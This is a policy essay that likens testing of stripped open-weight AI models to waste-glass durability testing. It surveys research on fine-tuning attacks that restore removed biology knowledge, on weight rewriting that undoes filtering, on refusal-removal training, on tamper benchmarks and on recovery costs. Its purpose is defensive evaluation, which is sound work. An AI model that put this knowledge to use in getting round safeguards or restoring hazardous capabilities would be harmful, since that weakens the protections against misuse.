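|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 1 bit | 0.125 | 12 |
| Second to last | 1 bit | 0.281 | 16 |
| First | 1 bit | 0.5 | 19 |
| Never | None | 0.5 | 19 |

A model that saw the item first holds all the information about it, yet takes as long to recover as a model that never saw it. The example is very artificial, and the difference between 12 and 19 steps is modest. In a real model, rounding and noise could easily erase a weight that small. But a certificate has to hold in every case, so even an artificial counterexample is enough to refute a rule based on information alone.

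Rosati and colleagues looked for the same effect in a real language model with 160 million parameters. They kept the amount of training on a target task fixed and moved it earlier or later in a long run of other training. Recovery tended to be faster when the target material came later. The change was sharp near the end of the run on one task and slight on the other. They didn't measure how much information these models held, so only the one-weight example shows that the information can stay the same while recovery time changes.

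### No information, immediate recovery

The paper's strongest counterexample to the idea is a model that holds no information about the correct answer but recovers in one training step. The input X is +1 or −1, and the correct answer is X itself. The model answers a·X, and the developer releases it with a = 0, so it answers 0 whatever the input. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One gradient descent step of size 1 therefore moves a to 1, which makes every answer correct.

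The knowledge came back quickly because the model already represented the input in a convenient form and only had to connect it to the answer. The same may be true of a filtered language model if training on the permitted subjects has given it most of what the forbidden subject requires.

A slightly larger model gives a less discouraging result. Suppose its answer is a·b·X, where a and b are weights. The developer can release it with a = 0 and b = 1, or with both weights at 0, and neither version reveals anything. Gradient descent recovers the first version in one step of size 1, but it never moves the second because the slope is zero for both weights. Two models with identical outputs and identical information can therefore differ in whether they recover at all.

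The stuck version is not secure, though. If an attacker first nudges both weights to 0.01, the same training reaches a loss below 0.001 in seven steps. The stuck version's certificate covers plain gradient descent, but not a family of attacks that includes such a nudge.

Rosati and colleagues built something similar on top of a real language model whose weights they held fixed. They made 14 versions of a component for sorting news stories by topic. All 14 gave the same output for every story, so the outputs contained no information about the topic. Under identical fine-tuning, the quickest version recovered in one step, another took 306, and six had not recovered after 500. Five of those six were slow only because the step size didn't suit them. With a suitable step size, they would have followed the same path as the quickest.

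In another test, they trained a very small language model on news topics and then scrubbed two of the topics from it. The scrubbed model took about 252 steps to recover, while a copy that had never had the news training took only about 75. Evidently, general language training had prepared the copy well, and scrubbing had left the other model less able to learn. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the scrubbed model was much better at the remaining topics (96 per cent accuracy against 34). Still, it suggests that a capability a model has never learned isn't necessarily slow to acquire.

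### Rewriting the filtered model

Many sets of weights give exactly the same outputs and hold the same information, but they can differ in curvature, so some train faster than others. If an attacker can switch from one set to another with little compute, a certificate can guarantee no more than the recovery time of the fastest-training equivalent set.

This matters for Deep Ignorance, the filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues reported was resistant through 10,000 steps. Rosati and colleagues found in their October paper that rewriting the model's weights without changing its outputs erased most of its recorded advantage over the unfiltered model. They fine-tuned each version on 1,172 WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested it on 100 others. The table gives the final accuracy, averaged over three runs.

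| Model | Questions used for training (%) | Held-out questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9 | 60.0 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3 | 54.0 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5 | 42.7 |

Rewriting closed the whole gap on the questions used for training and narrowed it from 14.7 points to 6 on the held-out questions. Those 6 points are six questions out of 100, and the rewritten model's score varied by about 5 points between runs, so the remaining difference could be real or due to chance.

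The last row shows that the team made the unfiltered model look slightly more resistant than the filtered one without removing anything from it. Slow recovery therefore does not show that filtering was the cause.

Three runs at one budget and one step size are weak evidence about filtering in general. The team tried a faster form of the filtered model but not of the unfiltered one, though by its own argument a fair test would compare the fastest form of each. If the unfiltered model also has a faster form, some of the filter's advantage would return.

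The paper's introduction says the Deep Ignorance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the way the weights happen to be written. The team later limits this conclusion to these runs and this budget, which is all the evidence supports. The team did not give a rewritten model the longer test that O'Brien and colleagues used, which included scientific papers and harder questions.

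O'Brien and colleagues, who last revised their paper in February 2026, seem not to have published a reply. Five of them, including Casper and O'Brien, also worked on *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), which came out in August, two months before the rewriting result. That paper concludes that safeguards added after pretraining have withstood only several hundred steps when tested by people other than their developers. It also suggests that running such methods for longer, or during pretraining, might protect better.

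Filtering can still help, and Rosati and colleagues don't argue otherwise. Removing information can slow an attack by raising the starting loss or by leaving the model less prepared to learn. A bound can also be useful when faster forms exist, as long as even the fastest is slow. To prove such a bound, a developer would have to show that there is a limit on how much progress any permitted attack could make at every step, even as the attack keeps changing the model.

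In the theory behind Minor Component Unlearning, Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot reliably reverse changes to the minor components of a model's representations, even with unlimited training steps, because the training signals for those components cancel out across a batch. That would be a very strong guarantee, but the argument treats the model's response to small weight changes as fixed throughout training. It also assumes that the attacker's text has the same dominant patterns as the developer's, and an attacker can choose text with different ones.

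### What the weights can predict

A property that doesn't guarantee slow recovery might still predict which models will resist recovery better. The simplest candidate is how far unlearning moved the weights. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) studied this in small image classifiers, which they could retrain without the unwanted pictures to see what true removal looks like. After unlearning, the classifiers recognised about half of a set of unusual aeroplane pictures. Fine-tuning only on other pictures raised this to nearly 100 per cent for many of the unlearning methods, while the retrained model stayed at 50 per cent. The models whose weights had moved furthest from the original resisted best.

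Distance is easy to increase without removing anything, however, because random damage also moves the weights. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, propose a score that takes account of which weights moved:

score = cos(F, D) − cos(R, D)

D is the squared change in each weight. F and R measure each weight's importance for the forget and retain domains, respectively. The cosine measures how closely two patterns match, so the score is high when unlearning has mainly changed weights that matter for the forget domain. The reasoning is that fine-tuning can change a weight only if the training text uses it. Text on other subjects would not change those weights, but this protection weakens once the attacker has text from the forget domain.

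The team compared the score with the amount of knowledge that returned in 30 unlearned models when the attacker had both kinds of text. The rank correlation was −0.78, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. For distance, it was only −0.36. Without the models made with the team's own unlearning method, the correlations were −0.74 for the score and −0.10 for distance. That is a good result for a score that doesn't require running an attack, but the models were small, with one or three billion parameters, and the knowledge was about fictional authors. The score also separates broad types of unlearning better than it ranks similar methods.

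Both measures depend on how the weights are written. A developer could get a better figure by rewriting an unlearned model's weights in a way that changes their distance from the original, and probably the model's score, without changing anything the model does.

A model can also seem to resist recovery because unlearning has broken it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured how much unlearning had changed the internal structure of 11 models, then fine-tuned them to see how much they regained. Models with large changes confined to the target subject regained a lot, including 27 percentage points for RMU. Some others regained little because unlearning had ruined their performance on all subjects. Across all 11, larger changes on the target subject were associated with more recovery (rank correlation 0.65). This is partly because a model that unlearning barely changed has almost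 nothing to recover.

Other researchers accept that they have to fine-tune the model and try to learn more from doing so. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much usable information a model takes in during training:

E = Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓ_final)

ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th training example just before the model learns from it, and ℓ_final is the average loss on new examples once training is over. With the losses in bits, suppose that four successive examples cost 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2, and that the final loss is 0.2. The model has then taken in 1.8 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 0 = 2.9 bits. The idea is that bringing out a hidden ability should take little information and teaching a new one should take more, which would help to tell whether a capability was sealed in or absent. But the result depends on the training method, and a developer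 can get it only by running the fine-tuning.

*DETER* (2026), a November paper on suppressing a subject during pretraining, also measures resistance by attack, in the same way as Rathi and Radford.

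## What would a qualification procedure for a stripped model contain?

No known measurement of the weights can guarantee that a capability will be slow to recover. A developer who wants to publish a stripped model, meaning one from which it has removed or withheld a dangerous capability, therefore has to attack the model first and judge the results. Adapted from waste glass, the procedure would have seven steps:

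1. Define the inventory: which capability is missing, and what score counts as getting it back.
2. Choose a reference for the recovery cost, as glass makers use the EA glass.
3. Fix a suite of stress tests.
4. Have several laboratories run the suite on the same weights.
5. Set the acceptance rule before anyone sees the results.
6. Apply the rule to each checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, that the developer plans to release.
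7. Repeat the tests as attacks improve.

Nobody seems to have carried out all seven. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that there is no standard procedure for testing models under tampering. Its team knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with fine-tuning attacks before release.

### Stating what is missing

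A glass maker has to know how much boron was in the glass to interpret the amount found in the water. Similarly, to tell when a capability has returned, an AI developer has to know what the model could do before the removal, or what it would have been able to do without it. Rosati and colleagues, for example, set a target of 60 per cent on WMDP, which was higher than the score a model needed to have recovered the capability.

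OpenAI has started on an inventory. Under its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" level for biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attackers could push gpt-oss to that level, using four sets of biology questions with human expert scores for comparison. On one of them, a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, a strong expert scored 54 per cent.

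However, the definition and the tests are only loosely connected. Most of the questions are harmless stand-ins, and no formula converts a score of 54 per cent into a conclusion about novices, so OpenAI left that judgement to an internal committee. An inventory for a stripped model would also need to limit how much of the retain domain the developer may lose, because a model stripped of all its knowledge is easy to make but useless.

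### Two possible references

A recovery cost of $50,000 is hard to interpret without a baseline, and one possible baseline is a model that never learned the subject. The developer trains a second model in the same way but without the dangerous material, then measures how much fine-tuning each model needs to gain the dangerous capability. If they need the same amount, unlearning has worked as well as leaving the subject out. Maiwald and colleagues had pairs of this kind for their protein models. For a large language model, the second training run could cost as much as the first, so developers would probably have to compare smaller versions and assume that the result holds at full size.

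This reference shows whether the removal worked, but not whether recovery is expensive. Restoring viral proteins to models trained without them cost less than $80. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, a study published by Scale Labs, likewise reports that fine-tuning quickly restored excluded knowledge in some cases, and that filtered models may still hold useful signals in their internal representations, which a very simple probe can read. Producers of waste glass have to beat the EA glass, and a stripped model should also have to beat its reference, because matching a model that can be restored for less than $80 would not be reassuring.

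The other candidate is the easiest alternative route to the same capability, such as a rival open model, a jailbroken closed model, or a paid specialist. The spent-fuel standard is based on this reasoning, and the gpt-oss evaluation is an early example of it in AI.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, good data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's own training system. First they trained the model to stop refusing requests, which brought refusals close to zero without harming its general ability. Then they trained it further in biology and in hacking, with access to a web browser. They compared the results with those of three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and of OpenAI's closed model o3, which represented what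 an attacker could get by misusing a commercial service.

In biology, the fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of the four tests and did worse on the other three. It was generally the best of the open models, though often only by a small margin. On four other tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with browsing. In cybersecurity, the extra training made almost no difference. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network break-ins without hints.

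OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. The company released it, judging it unlikely to significantly advance what people could do in biology with open models.

The team didn't fine-tune the rival models, so it probably underestimated them. This error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer direction for a release decision. The team also never tried to restore the data OpenAI had removed, which included hazardous biology and roughly half of some other biology datasets. That is a more serious gap for anyone who wants to copy the method. The team mentions that restoring the filtered documents might raise the scores further, and this is the first attack to try on a stripped model.

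The filter may have had little effect. The team compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in this way. They found that gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general ability would suggest. The evaluation is therefore better evidence about the risks of an ordinary open model than about the risks of a stripped one.

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, made a similar comparison in 2026 before releasing its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* reports that versions fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests gave no help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or hacking tasks beyond what existing open models already give. Four outside organisations also tested the models. As described, the fine-tuning removed refusals but did not try to teach dangerous skills, so it was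 a milder test than OpenAI's. The company calls its approach a high-level framework, not a complete release standard.

Comparison with other routes also has a weakness, because the reference changes over time. Each new open model can pass by being only slightly more capable than the last, then become the reference for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of such steps could reach a dangerous level without any single release standing out, and advise developers to consider absolute risk too. Once somebody publishes an equally capable model with nothing removed, anyone can download it for free, so every stripped model passes. That result would be a fair assessment of the harm added by one more release, but it would be no reassurance about the total harm.

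A procedure could use both references. The never-taught model is better for checking the removal method, and the easiest other route is better for judging whether a release adds danger. An absolute limit, such as OpenAI's High level, would stop the second reference from gradually rising.

### Building the stress tests

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the largest published suite of tampering tests, subjected 21 open models to nine kinds of attack, including fine-tuning on harmful examples, fine-tuning on harmless ones, and disturbing the model's internal representations. For each pairing of model and attack, a program searched for the most damaging settings over 40 trials, for a total of 7,560. The models had up to eight billion parameters. A few extra runs found that models with 32 and 70 billion were about as easy to tamper with.

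The team measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a score from 0 to 1 for how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answers harmful requests. An attack counted only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning. This condition excludes attacks that wreck the model. Without it, the search made one eight-billion-parameter model highly harmful but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59 to 18 per cent. Even with the condition, the most harmful attack on each of the 21 models scored above 0.74, including on the five with special defences.

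TAR, which trains against simulated attackers, lowered the worst score by 0.12. But the defended model scored about 18 per cent on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45 per cent for the undefended one. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

A developer who tests only with weak attacks could approve a defence that barely works. In one experiment, researchers tuned a defence called Booster against a deliberately weak attack, with few training steps and little harmful data. On one model, the tuning lowered the score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. After full-strength fine-tuning, every defended model in the experiment still scored at least 0.82.

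The TamperBench experiments concern refusals, so the benchmark is not yet a test for stripped models. A model can comply with a harmful request and give a confident answer that gets the science wrong, and StrongREJECT does not directly check the science. Hossain and colleagues say the software could also evaluate methods that keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but they have not yet used it that way.

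TamperTest does measure knowledge. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, fine-tune a model for 500 steps and stop every 100 steps to test it. They then combine the results into a tamper resistance integral:

TRI = ∫ S(t) · C(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = T

- t is the number of fine-tuning steps so far, and T is the total.
- S, for safety, is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong.
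- C, for capability, is its average score on three general tests.

Multiplying safety and usefulness at each point gives a model little credit for being safe at one moment and useful at another. The published values lie between 0 and 1, so they are evidently the integral divided by T, which is the average over the run.

TAR came last of 11 models, with a score of 0.145. Its high average safety score, 0.917, means that it got only about 8 per cent of the questions right. Blind guessing gets 25 per cent, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers at all. Its average capability was 0.144. Two teams with different tests therefore agree that TAR's protection reduces the model's capability too much.

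The integral would make a poor basis for an acceptance rule, though. A made-up example shows why. Suppose that a stripped model starts at guessing level on WMDP, so that S is 0.75, and that its capability stays at 0.7 throughout. By the first check, at 100 steps, it has fully recovered, and S is 0.35 from then on. Joining the measured points with straight lines gives:

[½ × (0.525 + 0.245) × 100 + 0.245 × 400] / 500 = 0.273

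An ordinary, unstripped model would score 0.245. The stripped model's result is the same whether it recovered after 20 steps or 90. This range matters because the unlearned models that Rosati and colleagues attacked passed their target within 20 to 66 steps at the fastest setting.

The ranking also doesn't separate resistance to tampering from ignorance of biology, since any model that is good at general tests and weak at biology would do well. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no added tamper defence, came first. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully chosen training data may be the reason. Small differences between scores mean little because each test had only 100 questions. For a release decision, the effort needed to first reach a stated score is easier to interpret than an area under a curve.

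A suite also needs attacks that involve no training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, tried two kinds on three models, two of which had safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. One kind manipulated the prompt and the start of the model's answer, and the other suppressed the internal signal associated with refusing. Harmful answers rose substantially, even from the safeguarded models. The study calls for tests of prompts, representations and weights before release.

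Like TamperBench, that study was about refusals. How far its warning applies to a stripped model depends on whether the knowledge is hidden or absent. Prompts and changes to representations may bring out hidden knowledge. If the knowledge is absent, an attacker can still supply it in a document. A test suite for stripped models should therefore include supplied documents as well as fine-tuning.

It should also include ways of altering weights that developers rarely test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging two models, compressing the weights, and distillation. The procedure should also cover Rosati and colleagues' rewriting of a filtered model. Nobody yet knows which of these a test suite could leave out, and running every combination would cost too much.

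Glass laboratories test a reference glass alongside each new one to catch mistakes in the test. AI laboratories could do the same with a model whose removed capabilities are known to be easy to recover. If a laboratory's attacks cannot quickly undo RMU, which others have undone in about 23 steps, its failure to break a new model is not evidence that the model resists attack.

### Several laboratories, one set of weights

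The PCT became a standard only after seven laboratories had tested the same glasses by the same written method. No one seems to have run a similar trial for tampering tests. Such a trial would be easier for weights than for glass in one respect, because laboratories can copy weights exactly, while each batch of crushed glass differs slightly.

Existing outside tests were not designed to measure how closely testers agree. Thinking Machines gave each of its four testers a different subject, so their results cannot be used to estimate how much two laboratories would differ on the same one. Independent attacks on published defences have been more informative because, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes, they have often succeeded much sooner than the developers' own tests suggested.

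The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) (GPAI means general-purpose AI) commits companies that follow it to giving enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The companies may not normally delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But this commitment is part of monitoring after release, which is too late to prevent the release of open weights.

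A multi-laboratory trial for AI would need two parts. In the first, every laboratory would run the same fixed suite of tests, and close agreement would show that the instructions were clear. In the second, each laboratory would try to recover the capability by any method, using as few resources as it could. Disagreement is useful in this part, because the trial would take the lowest amount any laboratory needed as its result.

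### Who sets the pass mark?

So far, nobody has set a qualification procedure for stripped models. The nearest thing to a legal requirement is the EU's Code of Practice, which gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission describes the Code's safety chapter as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The chapter's drafters assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such companies, according to a statement in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

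Under Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, these companies commit to safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", taking into account how they release the model. The measure doesn't specify how many fine-tuning steps or what attack cost the safeguards must withstand. Measure 4.1 requires companies to define risk tiers by measurable capabilities and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that failed to bring out a model's full ability, later improvements in capability, and people getting around the safeguards. These are the right things to allow for, but each company chooses the size of its margin.

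The Code's security rules also include a comparison with other routes. A company does not have to protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one.

The November 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI is more specific about tests. Tse and colleagues write that developers need to run worst-case evaluations under adversarial fine-tuning before an open release. They would also set the danger threshold lower for open models than for closed ones, because developers cannot add controls to an open model after release.

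The framework sorts models into three zones. Green models are fit for full release because their risk remains broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. Yellow means restricted or staged release, and red means no release for now. The boundaries depend on an overall judgement about where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after fine-tuning, and how well society could cope. Thresholds for open weights are still unset, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

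### A worked decision

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has removed virology from an open model. The original scored 45 per cent on a private set of hard questions and the stripped version scores 27 per cent, so the developer counts a return to 45 per cent as recovery. It estimates that the cheapest other way to get the same help, paying a specialist, would cost $40,000. It applies the tenfold margin that experts advised the IAEA to adopt and decides to release the model only if recovery costs at least $400,000.

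Three laboratories attack the model and report their cheapest successful recovery, including data, staff and computing.

| Laboratory | Recovery cost |
|---|---|
| A | $620,000 |
| B | $480,000 |
| C | $900,000 |

The lowest figure is $480,000, so the model passes.

The developer could instead have applied the rule for glass and taken the value two standard deviations below the average. With an average of about $667,000 and a standard deviation of about $214,000, that gives $239,000, nearly six times the cost of the other route. But the standard deviation only measures how much these three laboratories differed, not how much cheaper a method that none of them tried might be. The rule is much safer for glass because water can't devise a better way to attack it.

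The model could pass even the stricter rule and still be unsafe to release. A fourth group might later find a method that needs far less data and costs $30,000. That is a sixteenth of laboratory B's figure, well outside the tenfold margin, and would make the stripped model the cheapest route of all. Differences of this size are plausible, since a change of setting alone made TAR fail at least seven times sooner in Rosati and colleagues' tests.

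The cost could also fall sharply without a new method or any change to the weights since they passed. If laboratory B spent $430,000 of its $480,000 on collecting and checking suitable text, and somebody later publishes a similar collection, the next attacker would pay $50,000.

Third, the developer may have misjudged the reference. If specialists would actually charge $200,000, the rule should have required $2 million. An estimate that is too low makes the rule easier to meet, much as a high reading for the EA glass does. The developer has a commercial incentive to estimate low, which is a good reason to have someone else make the estimate.

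Finally, the target score may be too high. If a model that scores 38 per cent is already useful to an attacker, all three laboratories trained for longer than an attacker would need to, and their cost estimates are too high. Ruling this out would require evidence that links scores to real tasks, like the evidence glass researchers gathered for boron and technetium.

### Every release, and every new attack

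Every copy of a released model is identical, so a developer needs to qualify each version only once, whereas a glass plant has to control thousands of canisters. The developer should test the version it releases. OpenAI ran its attacks on a nearly finished checkpoint of the larger gpt-oss model and relied on the checkpoint's similarity to the final model. It concentrated on the larger model because that one was more capable.

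A developer can reasonably infer a model's capability from tests of a similar model, but inferring its resistance to tampering this way is riskier. In TamperBench, further training after pretraining seemed to make Qwen3 models slightly harder to tamper with and Llama 3 models slightly easier. In TamperTest, the Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters scored higher than both a smaller and a larger one.

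Under the EU's Code, companies need not give outside evaluators access to a model that counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains three models together, demonstrates that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to a smaller one. This saves work, but for stripped models the company should at least repeat a short test on each version, as glass plants do with the Product Consistency Test (PCT).

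Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to a model's training data, later training, design, tool use or the way the developer releases it. A procedure for stripped models would also need triggers from outside the model, such as a new attack, a newly published dataset or a sharp fall in computing prices. Companies could include these triggers under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security*, which requires them to report the foreseeable conditions under which their case for release would no longer hold.

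A failed retest can change the decision only while the developer still controls the weights. The Code lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the possible responses to an unacceptable risk, but nobody can recall weights from private computers. After release, a bad result can still be used to warn defenders and model-hosting websites, and it can keep the developer from using the same method again.

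Releasing a model in stages leaves more time for such results to arrive. Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then offered broader access over the internet, and published the weights last. The framework's account of this release mentions safety evaluations only in general terms, so it is unclear whether they included worst-case fine-tuning. A developer with a stripped model could invite attacks on it before publishing the weights, and withhold them if any attack succeeded with few resources.

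## Where does the comparison break, and does each break matter?

AI models differ from waste glass in at least eight ways that affect testing. Most of these differences change what a developer has to test but leave the comparison useful. The two more serious differences are that nobody has found anything that slows fine-tuning the way saturated water slows corrosion, and that one successful attacker can give the result to everybody else.

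### Attackers search for weaknesses

Groundwater attacks glass by the same few reactions however many canisters there are, but people who attack a model see how far one method got and then try another. Test results therefore have to be combined differently. Averaging results from ten laboratories that leach the same glass gives a better estimate of the true release. If the ten attack the same model instead, the result that matters is the least effort any of them needed to recover the capability, and further attempts can only lower it.

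Suppose each team has a 1 per cent chance of finding a way to recover a capability with few resources. The chance that three laboratories all miss it is 0.99³, or 97 per cent, so the developer will probably approve the model. After release, 300 more teams try. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they show how three competent laboratories could give a misleading result without making any mistakes.

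Training a model against simulated attackers doesn't solve this, because the training is only as good as the simulated attacker. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this weakness in *Position*, even though they argue for hard limits on what models can do. A small change in an attack's settings can be enough to get past the training.

Nuclear planners also faced intelligent opponents, so for plutonium they relied on red teams and expert judgement instead of leach tests. Outsiders attacking an AI model can adapt too, so a fixed set of attacks is good enough to compare two models but not to estimate what outsiders will achieve.

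### Fine-tuning can add what was never there

Water can only carry out what is already in the glass, but fine-tuning data add new information. A higher test score after fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that the weights still held the knowledge. The model may have learned it from the data, or may just have become better at taking the test.

O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on biological threats so that the science was wrong, hoping that training on false information would protect a model better than leaving the information out. But fine-tuning models trained on filtered data on the false papers often raised their scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. Since wrong text can't teach correct facts, the team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions.

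Deeb and Roger object to step counts for a related reason. Without a baseline, nobody can tell from the number of steps whether the knowledge was hidden or gone. Their test of held-back facts helps, and a developer could improve it by adding a model that never learned the subject:

hidden knowledge ≈ A_stripped(V) − A_never(V)

V is the set of held-back facts, and each A is one model's accuracy on V after the same fine-tuning on other facts. If the stripped model scores 60 per cent and the never-taught model scores 35, about 25 points came from knowledge left in the weights, and the other 35 came from guessing, test technique and general ability.

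General ability can account for much of what a filtered model gains from fine-tuning. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered protein model on non-viral proteins only. This closed 63 per cent of the gap on their main viral tests and 33 per cent on a second set, whose proteins were unrelated to the fine-tuning data. Because the model had received no viral data, the fine-tuning neither recovered hidden knowledge of viral proteins nor taught it directly.

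To judge a removal method, a developer needs to distinguish recovered capabilities from newly learned ones, but the distinction matters much less for deciding whether to release a model. A model that has just learned to help with a pathogen is as dangerous as one that has recovered that ability. The exception is when the attacker's fine-tuning data already contain everything the model would later explain, because the model then adds mainly convenience. Testers should therefore record what the data contained as well as what they cost.

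### Nothing seems to slow the attack

Glass corrosion can slow by a factor of 1,000 or more once dissolved silica builds up in the water. Fine-tuning would be limited in a similar way if each step towards the dangerous capability damaged the rest of the model, because the attacker would eventually have to stop.

Maiwald and colleagues measured this damage in their model with 650 million parameters. Recovery lowered the prediction loss on viral proteins by 0.36 to 0.44 nats, which means that the model typically gave the right amino acid 43 to 55 per cent more probability. It raised the loss on other proteins by 0.011 to 0.026 nats, which means 1 to 3 per cent less probability, a decline that few attackers would mind.

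Glass corrosion slows down while nearly all the waste is still inside, whereas fine-tuning slows down as the loss approaches its minimum, when the attacker already has the capability. Developers can also build in a defence that slows fine-tuning, such as the added curvature that wrecked a model before its score recovered, but an attacker who understands that defence can remove it first. The most effective limit on an attack may be a shortage of suitable text, which is not a property of the weights.

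Cautious repository planners don't rely on the slow stage of glass corrosion either, but they don't need to, because a repository can tolerate even the initial rate. A developer who assumes that capability recovery continues at its initial rate will usually have to expect recovery soon after release.

### Recovery gets cheaper

Radioactive waste slowly becomes less dangerous. Caesium-137, for example, loses about 11 per cent of its radioactivity in five years. But a capability in model weights doesn't decay, and the computing needed to restore it gets cheaper.

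Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by about 49 per cent a year since 2023, after inflation. At that rate, a fixed amount of computation that costs C₀ today will cost this much after t years:

C(t) = C₀ / 1.49^t

The table applies the formula to $400,000, the rough price suggested earlier for restoring a filtered subject to a model that cost $100 million to train. The outer columns use the two ends of Epoch AI's 90 per cent confidence interval.

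| Years after release | Growth of 36% a year | Growth of 49% a year | Growth of 66% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $400,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| 1 | $294,000 | $268,000 | $241,000 |
| 3 | $159,000 | $121,000 | $87,000 |
| 5 | $86,000 | $54,000 | $32,000 |

After five years, the same computation costs about a seventh as much. If a developer wants recovering the capability to still cost $400,000 by then, it must cost about $2.9 million at release.

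These figures are based on the purchase price of chips, but most attackers would rent them, and rents have recently risen. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that a one-year contract for an H100 chip cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 in mid-October 2026, and the median advertised price was $3.53. Restoring viral proteins to the largest protein model would have cost $20 to $34 at $1.70 an hour and $32 to $54 at $2.74. A chip shortage can therefore make recovery more expensive for a year or so, but a developer shouldn't count on one lasting five years.

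The amount of computation may not stay fixed either. Epoch AI's opinion piece *The least understood driver of AI progress* guesses that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls about tenfold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to fiftyfold. The estimate is for training from scratch, and better data may account for much of the improvement, so it may not carry over to recovery. If even a twofold yearly fall carried over, the $400,000 would drop to about $1,700 in five years.

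But the attacker's other options are also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of running frontier models at a given level of benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. If recovery and its alternatives get cheaper at the same rate, a stripped model will keep passing a test that compares their costs, even though more people can afford both. This is another reason to set an absolute limit too, and to treat any dollar figure as valid only for a stated period.

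Cheaper chips also make little difference when data are the main expense. If $430,000 of a $480,000 attack is spent on text, five years of progress in chips will lower the total only to about $437,000. The bigger danger is that somebody publishes a suitable dataset, and researchers have some control over this. O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents their filter removed, and Maiwald and colleagues kept back their models, the withheld sequences and the fine-tuning code.

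### One success is enough

If one waste canister in 1,000 fails, the leak contaminates one place and the other 999 still hold their waste. A restored model can be copied, so if one attacker in 1,000 restores it and posts it online, the other 999 can download it. An attack that cost $480,000 works out at $48 per person if 10,000 people download the result.

Repository planners can calculate a dose by adding up small releases from many canisters. That approach fails for models, because the average attacker's result is a very poor guide to what the public will end up with. Plutonium theft is a closer comparison, since a single theft could also be disastrous. But a stolen canister would have held about 29 kilograms of plutonium, which, unlike model weights, can't be copied.

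The people best able to pay for recovery may be the least willing to share the restored model. A government would probably keep it secret, and a criminal group might prefer to sell access. Websites can also remove copies, which makes them harder to find. This may all delay the spread, but a developer can't rely on everyone who restores the model to keep it private.

### A model has to stay useful

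Waste glass only has to hold waste. Its makers still have to compromise, because packing more waste into each canister saves money but can make the glass less durable. A model's usefulness is much harder to value than these savings, because it covers thousands of subjects, some of which require the knowledge the developer wants to remove. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, which vaccine developers need.

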